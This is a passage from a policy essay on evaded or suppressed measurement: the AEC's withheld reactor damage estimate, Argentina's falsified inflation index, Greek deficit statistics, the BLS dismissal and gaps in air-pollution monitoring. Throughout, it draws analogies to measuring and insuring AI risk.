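Either a high or a low estimate of the damage would have been awkward for the AEC. The coal industry was already asking why taxpayers had to insure reactors if they were safe, and a high estimate would help its campaign. But if the scientists assumed that the safety systems worked, the damage outside the plant would be so small that the nuclear industry might not seem to need federal insurance. Beck suggested publishing a short summary without damage figures, followed months later by a technical report that didn't relate its figures to insurance.

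The nuclear industry saw the drafts before Congress did. In January 1965 Beck showed them to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, which wanted the AEC to publish only a few bland phrases. Its chairman then proposed giving the Joint Committee a brief statement instead of a report. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the study.

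John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, argued for publication. He told his colleagues that the AEC was considering whether to allow reactors in cities while insisting that reactor owners still needed federal insurance. He said this implied that the risk was small enough for large populations to bear but too large for the companies, and that hiding the study would look even worse. He later went along with the other commissioners.

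On 18 June 1965, after Holifield had endorsed a draft, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a letter about the findings. He wrote that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957, that its consequences could be "substantially more" serious, and that the Act was therefore needed more than ever. Walker considers the letter an accurate summary of the findings, but one that deliberately obscured the work behind them.

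The Joint Committee also asked the AEC's safety advisers about a "maximum conceivable" accident. Manly (1965) replied for them in July, in *ACRS Response to JCAE Questions*, that the consequences at a large reactor would be "serious", but that such a catastrophe was even less likely than it had been ten years before. He gave no figures either. The Joint Committee recommended a ten-year extension in August, and Congress soon approved it by a large majority.

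Palfrey had mentioned the update in a speech. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, noticed and asked him for a copy in August. Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". That October, in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study. Ramey had already persuaded the editors of a trade journal, *Nucleonics*, not to write about it. The papers came out in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

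### Would the figures have misled people?

AEC officials reasonably objected to publishing Brookhaven's worst case because it meant little without a probability. The expected loss from a $17 billion accident is $34 million per reactor per year if the annual chance is one in 500, but only $17 if the chance is one in a billion. The AEC's data could not show which was closer to the truth, and newspapers would probably have printed the $17 billion without mentioning that its probability was unknown.

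But the AEC had faced the same problem in 1957 and had released WASH-740 with its warnings, and opponents of particular reactors had rarely mentioned it since. Beck had also drafted a section on probability that the AEC could have published with the damage estimate. And the AEC was willing to use the worst case when it helped. In his letter, Seaborg cited the greater consequences as a reason to extend the Act. The risk of misleading people might justify a careful introduction or even a delay, but it can't justify telling Pesonen that there was no report.

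The AEC's decision to withhold Brookhaven's damage estimate is about as clear a case of evasion as the historical record is likely to provide. The AEC did not know how likely a major accident was, but it had the damage estimate and could have published it for almost nothing. Walker's account contains no sign that military secrecy played a part, and AEC staff put the motive in writing. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed reactors, warned colleagues that opponents of reactor sites, "including the coal lobby", would ignore any statement about how unlikely the worst case was.

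Walker is somewhat more forgiving. He believes the update contained no vital new knowledge for engineers and that the AEC's decision to suppress it was "probably inevitable". But he also calls the decision inept, because too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret. He concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator.

### The study that an extension had to wait for

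In 1972 the AEC began another study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, set out to estimate the probabilities that Brookhaven had declined to give. It traced the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to a release of radioactive material, and multiplied the probabilities of the events in each sequence.

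The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire again in 1977, and in 1974 Congress passed a bill to extend it by five years. Under section 12, the extension would take effect only after the Joint Committee had evaluated WASH-1400 and Congress had been given 30 days to reject the extension. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), a file of advice to President Gerald Ford, records that twenty senators wanted to wait until independent experts had evaluated the study.

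The Joint Committee thought this unnecessary. Rasmussen had already testified that $560 million would cover every accident that could "reasonably be considered credible", and that a meltdown would probably be no worse than a major plane crash. The committee called the technical detail "beyond the ken of the layman" and didn't expect outside review to change the conclusions enough to matter. But Rasmussen's assurance depended on what counted as credible. The $17 billion accident that Brookhaven had estimated was thirty times the $560 million limit, and Congress could dismiss it only by trusting probabilities that outsiders hadn't yet checked.

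Ford vetoed the bill on 12 October 1974. He objected on constitutional grounds that Congress was asking for his approval "before it has given its own". He said he would have been glad to sign the rest of the bill, and he asked Congress to pass it again without the constitutional problem. The AEC had advised him to sign because it feared that Congress might not pass another extension. The Justice Department and the budget office had advised a veto, partly because an unconstitutional clause might invalidate the insurance. The White House file contains no evidence that Ford wanted to avoid the study, but his veto removed the one provision that made the insurance depend on it.

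The final version of WASH-1400 appeared in October 1975, and Ford signed a ten-year extension without the clause that December. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The senators had been right to ask for an independent review, but it came nearly three years after the extension.

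### Who needed to know the worst case?

While Congress was considering the 1965 extension, the insurance pools raised their cover to $74 million. The government's share fell by the same amount, so the total stayed at $560 million. The Act then divided the cost of an accident as follows.

| Damage ($ million) | Private insurers | Government | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
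| 560 | 74 | 486 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 74 | 486 | 6,440 |
| 17,000 | 74 | 486 | 16,440 |

The insurers covered damage only up to $74 million. They needed to know how likely an accident was to cost $10 million, or $74 million or more, but they would pay the same whether it cost $560 million or $17 billion. The operator's liability to the public wouldn't change either. A better estimate of the worst case was therefore worth almost nothing to the companies that would normally pay for one. It mattered to the people in the last column, who lived near reactors and mostly didn't know the estimate existed.

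Insurers did study the risks they covered. They priced each plant separately according to its type, use, size, location and containment, and developed inspection procedures. Their first quotation for Dresden was $250,000 a year. If the chance of a catastrophe was one in 100,000, the most pessimistic figure in WASH-740, the expected payout on $60 million of cover was only $600 a year. The premium also had to pay for smaller accidents, expenses and capital, and the pools promised to return much of it after ten years if losses stayed low. Even so, a price more than 400 times the expected catastrophe loss suggests that insurers had little confidence in the experts' estimates.

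The insurers also bargained over definitions that affected their own payments. In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of a serious accident to claim compensation by having plant owners give up most of their legal defences. The insurers feared many false claims about routine radiation, so the AEC limited the change to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and spent two years defining one. The final rule required both a substantial release, such as one that gave someone a whole-body dose of 20 rem, and substantial harm, such as five people dead or in hospital within thirty days. No insurer had a similar reason to press for publication of the $17 billion estimate.

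The Act was only partly responsible for this. Insurers limit what they will pay under most policies, and they would have stopped at $74 million even without a law. The Act made a larger difference to manufacturers and operators, which could otherwise have lost everything they owned. General Electric had threatened to leave Dresden unfinished because of the worst case, which it no longer had to take seriously after 1957. Without the Act, bankruptcy would still have limited its losses, but at a far higher level.

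It is harder to establish whether the limit also made companies careless. At the 1965 hearings, Adolph Ackerman, a critic of the Act, testified that utility managers were leaving safety to others, partly because of the indemnity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1965), the AEC's panel of safety advisers, replied that it had seen no evidence of this in its reviews of reactor proposals. Operators still had good reasons to prevent accidents, since an accident could destroy an expensive plant and end their business. The limit probably weakened their interest in finding out how large a disaster could be more than it weakened their interest in preventing one.

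The 1975 extension moved more of the cost to the industry. Cannon (1975), in *H.R. 8631*, set out the terms for President Ford. Private insurance had reached $125 million per accident, which left the government responsible for $435 million. If an accident at any plant cost more than the private insurance covered, every reactor's operator would have to pay a share, up to $5 million per reactor. At that rate, 87 reactors would replace the government's share entirely, and the limit on total liability would then rise as new reactors opened. Operators now had a financial stake in the safety of their competitors' plants. But their payments were capped however large the damage, so they still had little reason to study the worst case.

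That left Congress as the main body asking for such estimates. It requested the 1957 study and the 1964 update because it had to vote on the insurance, and in 1974 it tried to make another vote depend on WASH-1400. The Act's expiry dates gave Congress regular occasions to ask, but they also meant that the AEC had to produce its figures just when an alarming one could most damage the industry the agency was promoting. A version of the Act for AI would need to have someone other than the promoting agency make the estimate, and to require its publication before the vote.

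## Altered and contested economic figures in Argentina, Greece and the United States

Argentina's government altered the country's published inflation rate from 2007 until it lost the presidency in 2015. It couldn't withhold the rate without people noticing, because the national statistics institute, INDEC, published it every month and unions, shopkeepers and investors relied on it. The Atomic Energy Commission had been able to keep its damage estimate quiet because few people outside the agency were waiting for one.

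After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, it offered creditors peso bonds whose value rose with consumer prices in greater Buenos Aires. By 2007, Aragão and Linsi report, 39 percent of the public debt was tied to this price index, so every extra point of reported inflation cost the government money. The government also faced an election that year.

### How the government changed the index

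In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, asked to meet the institute's price statisticians. He pressed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, to tell him which products it included and the addresses of the shops where her staff collected prices. Aragão and Linsi, who interviewed her, presume that he wanted to pressure the shopkeepers. The law protected this information, and she refused. Moreno then sent his own staff to watch the work, called the method "unpatriotic" and demanded changes, eventually every day. The statisticians still refused. Secretly altering a few prices would have been difficult because the institute cross-checked every entry, and it would have barely changed such a large index.

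In late January 2007 the prices of lettuce and prepaid phone cards moved unexpectedly, which raised a legitimate question about how to count them. The government took the opportunity to replace Bevacqua with a loyalist, Beatriz Paglieri. Her team switched to a type of health insurance whose price had risen less. It stopped surveying hotels and used figures from the government's tourism office instead. It also left out some foods whose prices had moved "abnormally". When these changes did not lower the inflation rate enough, the team began dropping all prices that had risen more than 15 percent and replacing them with other figures, mainly prices that the commerce secretary had agreed with associations of producers or distributors.

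Suppose half the prices in an index rise by 10 percent and half by 30 percent, so inflation is 20 percent. If statisticians replace the second half with agreed prices that rise by 5 percent, published inflation falls to 7.5 percent. A statistician could defend a new source for hotel prices on technical grounds, but not the 15 percent rule, which rejects prices because they are high.

### Checking the rate against supermarket websites

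Provincial governments calculated their own indexes. Those for Rosario and Santa Fe had moved closely with the official Buenos Aires index until 2007, when it began to fall behind. The most detailed check was by Cavallo (2013), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Online and Official Price Indexes*, he used software that recorded supermarkets' online prices every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He averaged the price changes in each category, such as eggs or cleaning products, combined the categories using the official weights, and compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods.

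A supermarket's online prices might not represent prices across a country, so Cavallo ran the same test in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In all four, the online and official average inflation rates were close. Venezuela is a useful comparison because its inflation was higher than Argentina's and its official index still showed the high rate.

| Country | Online prices (% a year) | Official index (% a year) |
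|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| Venezuela | 27.43 | 29.38 |
| Argentina | 20.14 | 8.38 |

Over the three and a half years, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose 35 percent. The gap was about the same against the full consumer price index, which rose 8.5 percent a year according to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021).

Cavallo also looked for innocent explanations. He found similarly high inflation at a small online shop for richer customers and among the 597 products that had been under government price controls, because shops raised those prices quickly once the controls ended. He then rebuilt the basket of 45 basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011, its price had risen 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official figures. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online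 price jumped but the official price hardly changed.

The official inflation rate rose and fell with the online one but was much lower. When Cavallo built an index from a third of each day's online inflation, it closely matched the official series. He infers that officials probably changed the final total, which only a handful of people see, instead of thousands of separate prices. Aragão and Linsi describe a more sophisticated operation that worked mostly through choices of method and became blunt only towards the end. But their detailed evidence comes mainly from the first months of 2007, and Cavallo's data start that October. His explanation fits the later period better, because none of the alternative methods he tried produced a rate as low as the official one, even when he kept only the goods with the lowest inflation in each group.

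### What the false rate did to bondholders

Take an inflation-linked bond with a principal of 100 pesos, true inflation of 25 percent and official inflation of 10 percent. After n years, the principal keeps this share of its original buying power:

(1.10 / 1.25)^n = 0.88^n

| | Principal the holder gets | Principal at true inflation | Shortfall | Buying power lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 110.0 | 125.0 | 15.0 | 12% |
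| After three years | 133.1 | 195.3 | 62.2 | 32% |

The holder also receives less interest, because the government calculates it on the principal. At a rate of 5 percent, third-year interest on the final principal is 6.7 pesos instead of 9.8.

The real losses were of a similar size. If Cavallo's online index is a fair measure, a bond that followed the official index from October 2007 to March 2011 lost about a third of its value. Understating inflation by 12 percentage points on 39 percent of its debt saved the government almost 5 percent of its total debt in a year. Aragão and Linsi found that the government also repaid a large share of these bonds at a favourable price by the end of 2013.

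The scheme works best against people who already hold the bonds. A new buyer who expects prices to rise 25 percent in a year will pay only 88 pesos today for a bond expected to pay 110 pesos at the end of that year. Investors who recognize that the index is false therefore demand a discount, much as an insurer raises a premium when it suspects that a government is hiding a bad result. Existing holders could sell only at a similar discount. They would also have had trouble suing, because the government paid the official rate their contracts promised.

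The false inflation rate benefited another group of creditors, who held Argentine securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. Real growth is the growth in the money value of output after subtracting inflation, so understating inflation makes growth look higher. Cavallo calculated that, if online prices were right, the economy grew only 0.5 percent in the year to March 2011, compared with an official figure of about 10 percent. INDEC had allowed the broader price measure used to calculate real GDP to rise faster than the consumer index. Otherwise, growth would have looked impossibly high for several years. The two measures had moved together from 1994 to 2006, so their later divergence was another sign that something was wrong with the official figures.

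In 2014 Argentina changed the base year for its GDP figures from 1993 to 2004. It then reported growth of about 3 percent for 2013, just below the level that would have triggered a payment, and paid nothing. Investors sued in London. In April 2023 the High Court ruled that Argentina owed about €1.3 billion on the euro-denominated securities, and Argentina lost its appeals the next year. The case was about how the contract adjusted for a new base year, so the ruling doesn't establish that anybody falsified the growth figure. But unlike the holders of inflation-linked bonds, these investors had a formula they could take to court.

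Saving money may not have been the original aim. Bevacqua thought the government wanted to play down inflation before the election. Cavallo considers the savings on debt negligible compared with the damage to the economy. He thinks the government was probably trying to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit what it had done. The savings would still have been a reason to continue.

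### Living with a number nobody believed

Private economists published their own estimates, and the government objected that their samples were too small. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they continued to publish. Cavallo reports that most gave in, and seven provinces, which depended on federal tax money, announced that they would stop publishing their indexes.

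Officials could not stop software that read supermarket websites from abroad. Cavallo had begun publishing a daily index on his own site. *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), the site's history, describes how the work grew into the Billion Prices Project at MIT and then a company, PriceStats. The government didn't fully trust its own rate either. It raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, roughly in line with the independent estimates. But it kept using the official rate to measure poverty, which it put at 9.9 percent of the population, while Cavallo's prices implied 25.9 percent.

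The public seems to have made a similar correction. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia used surveys and experiments to study how Argentines formed their inflation expectations. People adjusted for the bias in the official rate but still learned from its movements, which makes sense if the government was publishing a fairly steady fraction of actual inflation.

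In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, the first time it had done this to any member. People who followed Argentina had already distrusted the official inflation rate for years, so they learned little from the censure, though it gave their doubts official weight. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the consumer price index.

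People could thus learn the true inflation rate fairly quickly from private estimates, but those estimates couldn't change contracts tied to the official rate. The estimates also depended on prices that anyone could look up, whereas companies keep most records of AI failures to themselves.

### Greece: prosecuting the man who corrected the deficit

Greece's government had less freedom than Argentina's to alter economic figures because Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks the deficits that member states report. In 2004 it emerged that Greece had misreported the figures it used to join the euro. The EU responded in 2005 with a code of practice that called for statisticians to be professionally independent.

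Greece's figures were wrong again within a few years. In April 2009 the government forecast a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year. In October a newly elected government raised the estimate to 12.5 percent. The figure rose to 13.6 percent in April 2010 and 15.4 percent that November, and later revisions changed it only slightly. Some of the first increase was innocent, because the April figure was a forecast and the recession had reduced tax revenue.

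Other errors are harder to excuse. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* quotes a January 2010 Eurostat report on interest payments that affected Greece's 2008 deficit. The finance ministry's debt office sent its superiors the correct figure, €495 million, but they changed it to €45 million before it reached the statisticians. Eurostat called this misreporting and attributed it to the superiors, but gave no reason for the change.

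Andreas Georgiou, who wrote that paper, took over the Greek statistics office in August 2010. He had previously worked at the IMF, and he established the 15.4 percent figure, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Most of the upward revision had therefore happened before he arrived, as had Greece's first rescue loan, in May 2010. Critics nevertheless accused him of inflating the deficit and pushing the country deeper into austerity. Prosecutors pursued the accusation for years. Xafa's *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) recounts that he was cleared of it for the third time in 2019.

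Georgiou was convicted on a narrower charge, that he had sent the corrected figures for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of his office's board. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016. But a second trial in 2017 ended in a suspended two-year sentence, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018, the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) reports. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

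The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2025 and annulled the conviction in the summer of 2026. The court found that the 2017 judges had misinterpreted the law, according to *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη*, a column in the newspaper *Ta Nea* (2026). It thereby accepted the European code's rule that the head of a statistics office alone decides on methods and on what to publish and when. The EU had adopted that rule because of Greece.

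Georgiou also faced criminal and civil cases for "simple slander", brought by the official who had produced deficit figures that Eurostat could not validate. The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that under Greek law, even a true statement can be simple slander if it damages someone's reputation. The Supreme Court annulled his criminal conviction for legal errors. Amstat News (2023) reported that in May 2023 the court also annulled a 2021 ruling against him.

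The EU accepted the corrected deficit, and none of these prosecutions gives a reason to doubt it. But they made honest reporting riskier. A statistician who suspected a similar error today would know that Georgiou spent fifteen years in court for correcting one, and might choose not to investigate.

### The United States: a dismissal, but no false figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added few jobs in July. It also revised its earlier counts for May and June down by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the report. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that Trump offered no evidence.

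The job count comes from a survey of employers and is routinely revised. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all the replies are in, then updates it in each of the next two months. Once a year it also adjusts the count to match tax records that cover nearly all employers. Suppose 60 of 100 firms answer on time and report 60 new jobs between them. The first estimate for all 100 firms is 100 jobs. If the other 40 firms later report ten new jobs between them, the total drops to 70, although nobody has made a mistake or changed the method. The bureau could avoid revisions by publishing later, but businesses and the central bank want the early estimate.

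A large revision is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. Much stronger evidence would be the kind found in Argentina, such as a rule for discarding unwelcome replies or a lasting gap between official and independent figures. No such evidence has appeared for the period before the dismissal or since. Mutikani notes that the bureau has since reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026 and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. On 7 August 2026 it published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Hours later the Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. Trump had withdrawn his first nominee, E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, after opposition from some Republicans.

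The dismissal showed that a president was willing to punish a statistician for bad news. Argentina's manipulation also began with a dismissal, and in February 2007 outsiders had little proof that the index was false. The proof came over the following months, as the official inflation rate fell below provincial rates. Observers of the BLS had good reason to worry in August 2025 and to watch for a similar gap. The BLS has since published unwelcome figures for more than a year, which is good evidence that the pressure has not changed the numbers so far.

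The bureau's larger problem in late 2026 was a shortage of staff and data. It was still publishing on schedule, including its *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) for November. But Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of the year, after many experienced staff were laid off or resigned in 2025. That year a lack of resources forced it to collect fewer consumer prices and drop about 350 indexes of producer prices. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn stopped it from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history.

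These gaps are missing measurements, but they show little sign of evasion. The shutdown closed much of the government and blocked favorable and unfavorable figures alike, and the bureau had been short of money under both parties. The administration did choose, however, to disband the outside boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data. It also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work mostly on policy. Erica Groshen, who led the BLS from 2013 to 2017, fears that the plan will reach statisticians as well. If it does, a future president could dismiss the people who calculate the figures as easily as Trump dismissed the official who announced them.

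## Air pollution that goes unmeasured on bad days

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an unemployment rate every month, so a missing one is conspicuous. Gaps in air pollution data are easier to overlook because American monitors routinely miss days, which federal rules allow. Economists have used satellite readings from those days to estimate what the monitors missed. Their studies are some of the best evidence on non-measurement.

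Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. According to *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), when a county breaches a limit, the state must impose a stricter clean-up plan, with more inspections and larger fines, and new factories must install the cleanest available equipment, whatever its price. If the breach lasts, the EPA can block highway funding. Zou cites an estimate that breaches cost manufacturers about $20 billion of revenue a year. Agencies must report their readings and breaches are expensive, so both q and L are high in the earlier inequality.

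### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many monitors for particles, the tiny specks of soot and dust that damage lungs and hearts, use filters that staff collect by hand. Running a monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes the sampling dates a year ahead.

Zou studied 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, using data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. The satellite measures how much sunlight the particles block, in squares 10 kilometres across. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and Zou found no gap in places where nobody had a reason to pollute more on unmonitored days.

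| Type of site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| The same, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day (same six-day calendar) | None detected |
| One-day-in-six monitor since closed | None detected |
| Same calendar, but pollutants with no federal limit | None detected |

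The bias is small. The annual limit for fine particles at the time was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If these percentages held at ground level, a county that reported exactly 15 would have had a true average of about 15.2, or about 15.9 with a 7 percent gap. The difference matters mainly to counties near the limit, which also have the most reason to want a lower reading.

The satellite data don't show who reduced the pollution. Zou doubts that factories did it alone, because they would have had to coordinate and, unlike local agencies, don't usually see the previous month's readings. The agencies also issue warnings that ask people to drive less on bad days, and these were about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. But that was only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing,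 where factories run at about 60 percent of capacity and can easily move production to another day. Some polluters probably did respond to the monitoring schedule, with or without encouragement from officials.

The monitors gave accurate readings. Whoever cut pollution on monitored days changed the activity being measured, much as a government can report less debt by paying its suppliers late. The five unmonitored days have an innocent explanation, since daily monitoring at every such site would cost about $12 million more a year. But when a Philadelphia oil refinery exploded in June 2019, the nearest monitor for hazardous chemicals was off, as scheduled, according to Undark's *To Skirt Air Pollution Oversight, States Can Play Hide and Seek* (2022). City officials, who had little data, said there was no immediate danger.

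### Monitors that stop when pollution is coming

In September 2013, two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days as political revenge, causing traffic jams. A particle monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, starting three days before the closure. This was its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and since the monitor stopped before the lanes closed, the timing may have been a coincidence.

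Local agencies issue alerts when they forecast high pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) compared, over several years, how often the monitor produced data within three days of an alert with how often it did so 11 to 30 days before or after. Across 21 alerts, the monitor produced data on 88 percent of the more distant days, about 78 percent of days within the three-day window, and about 60 percent of the alert days themselves. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the alerts with 21 random dates. Only 1.4 percent of the random sets produced such a large difference.

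They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day, in 167 counties from 2004 to 2015. About 5 percent, or 68 monitors, should have shown a significant difference by chance, but 11.7 percent, or about 159, did. The excess came from monitors that stopped more often around alerts, though the test can't show which monitors differed only by chance.

Broken equipment explains some gaps but not where they occurred. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia. Monitors in counties that had breached a limit were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged. Weather data did not help predict which days would be missing. EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reject this explanation because the monitors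 then missed the worst of the pollution. That shows any such maintenance was badly timed, but not that it was a pretext. Maintenance records could help settle the question by showing whether the work was necessary and how often agencies did it on clean days.

Under federal rules, turning off a monitor on bad days can lower a county's reported pollution. A monitor can usually miss a quarter of its scheduled days, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average. Suppose that in a 90-day quarter a county has 80 days at 12 micrograms and ten at 40. Its average is 15.1, just over the old limit. If the monitor is off for the ten bad days, the average is 12.

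The EPA treats power plants differently. Its Acid Rain Program can fill gaps in a plant's sulphur dioxide data with the highest value from the previous 720 hours if the plant records less than 90 percent of its hourly emissions. As with unravelling, a plant has little to gain by hiding a bad hour. Plants in the program now capture about 99.4 percent of their data. Mu and colleagues left their meeting with the impression that federal regulators worry much less about gaming by state governments than about gaming by companies.

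### Where agencies put the monitors

An agency can also avoid a bad reading by putting its monitor somewhere clean. Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*, compared the locations of ozone monitors with satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from burning fuel and helps form ozone. They divided the map into small squares. In 2015, a square with one standard deviation more nitrogen dioxide was 0.63 percentage points more likely to contain a state or local monitor in counties that had breached a limit, but only 0.17 points more likely in counties that met the limits. They also examined new monitors placed from 2005 to 2015. According to *Corbett A. Grainger*, a profile by CESifo, a research institute he visited, they found that local regulators tend to choose relatively clean places when federal oversight is limited, especially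 in poor or minority neighbourhoods.

A county that meets the limits has little to gain from a monitor in its dirtiest neighbourhood. But a county that breaches them may need monitors near its worst pollution to track the clean-up, which would produce the same difference without any evasion. Indiana's environmental agency told Undark that trees, buildings and a lack of electricity rule out some otherwise ideal sites, and EPA officials also reject the charge of strategic siting. An agency's choice of sites can also overstate pollution. *Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (2014) describes a black smoke monitoring network that exaggerated the number of breaches because it favoured polluted places.

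Siting is weaker evidence of intent than a well-timed shutdown because an agency chooses a site once, for many reasons. The satellite estimates are also less reliable for judging siting. The economist Meredith Fowlie described them to Undark as "informed guesses coming out of a very challenging prediction exercise". If the satellite consistently reads too high over one town, the error cancels out when Zou compares two days in that town, but not when Grainger and Schreiber compare that town with another.

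### China before and after automatic monitors

Chinese cities used to collect their own pollution readings and send them to the central government, which didn't check them. A day counted as "blue sky" if the pollution index was 100 or lower, and the government judged local officials by the number of such days. Without manipulation, there should be about as many days just above 100 as just below. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found a suspicious gap between the two counts in about half of the cities they studied from 2001 to 2010, mostly on days when false reports were hardest to detect. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, the gap in 37 large cities grew after 2003, when cities began to need 80 percent blue-sky days to qualify for a national award.

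A city could produce the same pattern honestly by closing factories whenever the index was about to pass 100, though it would have to judge this very precisely. The test also can't detect a city that lowers all its readings by the same proportion.

Researchers got a better test when the central government automated the monitors, mostly in 2012 and 2013, to send readings to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after the change. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after the change. Satellite readings showed no such jump, and the stations were still using the same equipment to measure these particles. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 had clearly been under-reporting.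 The problem was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

Some of the increase may have come from a new rule that a daily figure needed 20 hours of readings instead of 12. The missing hours in the old data may have been honest gaps, but leaving out the dirtiest hours was also one way to cheat. Either way, the published figures had been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply once the automatic readings began, although the government was also publicising pollution more at the time.

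Outsiders had noticed the problem years before. Steven Andrews, an American consultant, questioned Beijing's figures before the 2008 Olympics, and the city denied his allegations, as Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* recounts. That year the US embassy began publishing hourly readings from its own monitor, which were typically higher than the official ones. Greenstone and colleagues say the resulting public doubt helped bring about the reforms.

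After automation made readings harder to falsify, local governments found other ways to lower them. *Selective siting or strategic cleaning* (Peng, 2020) found that they cleaned up the areas around monitors first, which could account for 5 percent of the reported fall in fine particles from 2011 to 2017. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines a later reform that put outside firms in charge of the monitors. These firms became 16.6 percentage points more likely to win contracts from the cities they monitored, from a base of 12.5 percent. After such contracts, reported fine particle levels fell by 6 percent, but satellite measurements didn't change. The paper found that the reform had no effect on these contracts where the official was 58 or older, which suggests that younger officials were hoping for promotion.

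In both countries, local governments had some control over when, where or whether to measure pollution. Satellite data revealed the gaps because local officials could not reschedule the satellites or switch them off.

### Is there a satellite for AI?

Satellites can already measure one kind of harm from AI. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to study the turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50 percent higher than in the two previous years, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations. The nearest recently active official monitor was 25 kilometres away, and by May it had reported no data for 2026. Mississippi had classified the turbines as mobile sources, which exempted them from the emission limits for power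 plants. Qiang and colleagues estimate that more than 80 percent of the resulting deaths occur in other states, which gave Mississippi little reason to look closely, though the study has no evidence that the state avoided monitoring on purpose. The satellites measured only exhaust, so their data can't show how dangerous the data centre's AI models are.

An independent instrument for measuring AI risk would have to work without the cooperation of the government or the developer. Testing a public model through an ordinary customer account comes fairly close to this, because the developer doesn't know when to prepare. Insurance claims could show how much AI failures cost, and decoy computers could record how often AI agents attack them. But none of these methods measures the chance of a rare disaster, because tests measure ability, and claims and attack records cover only harms that have already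 begun.

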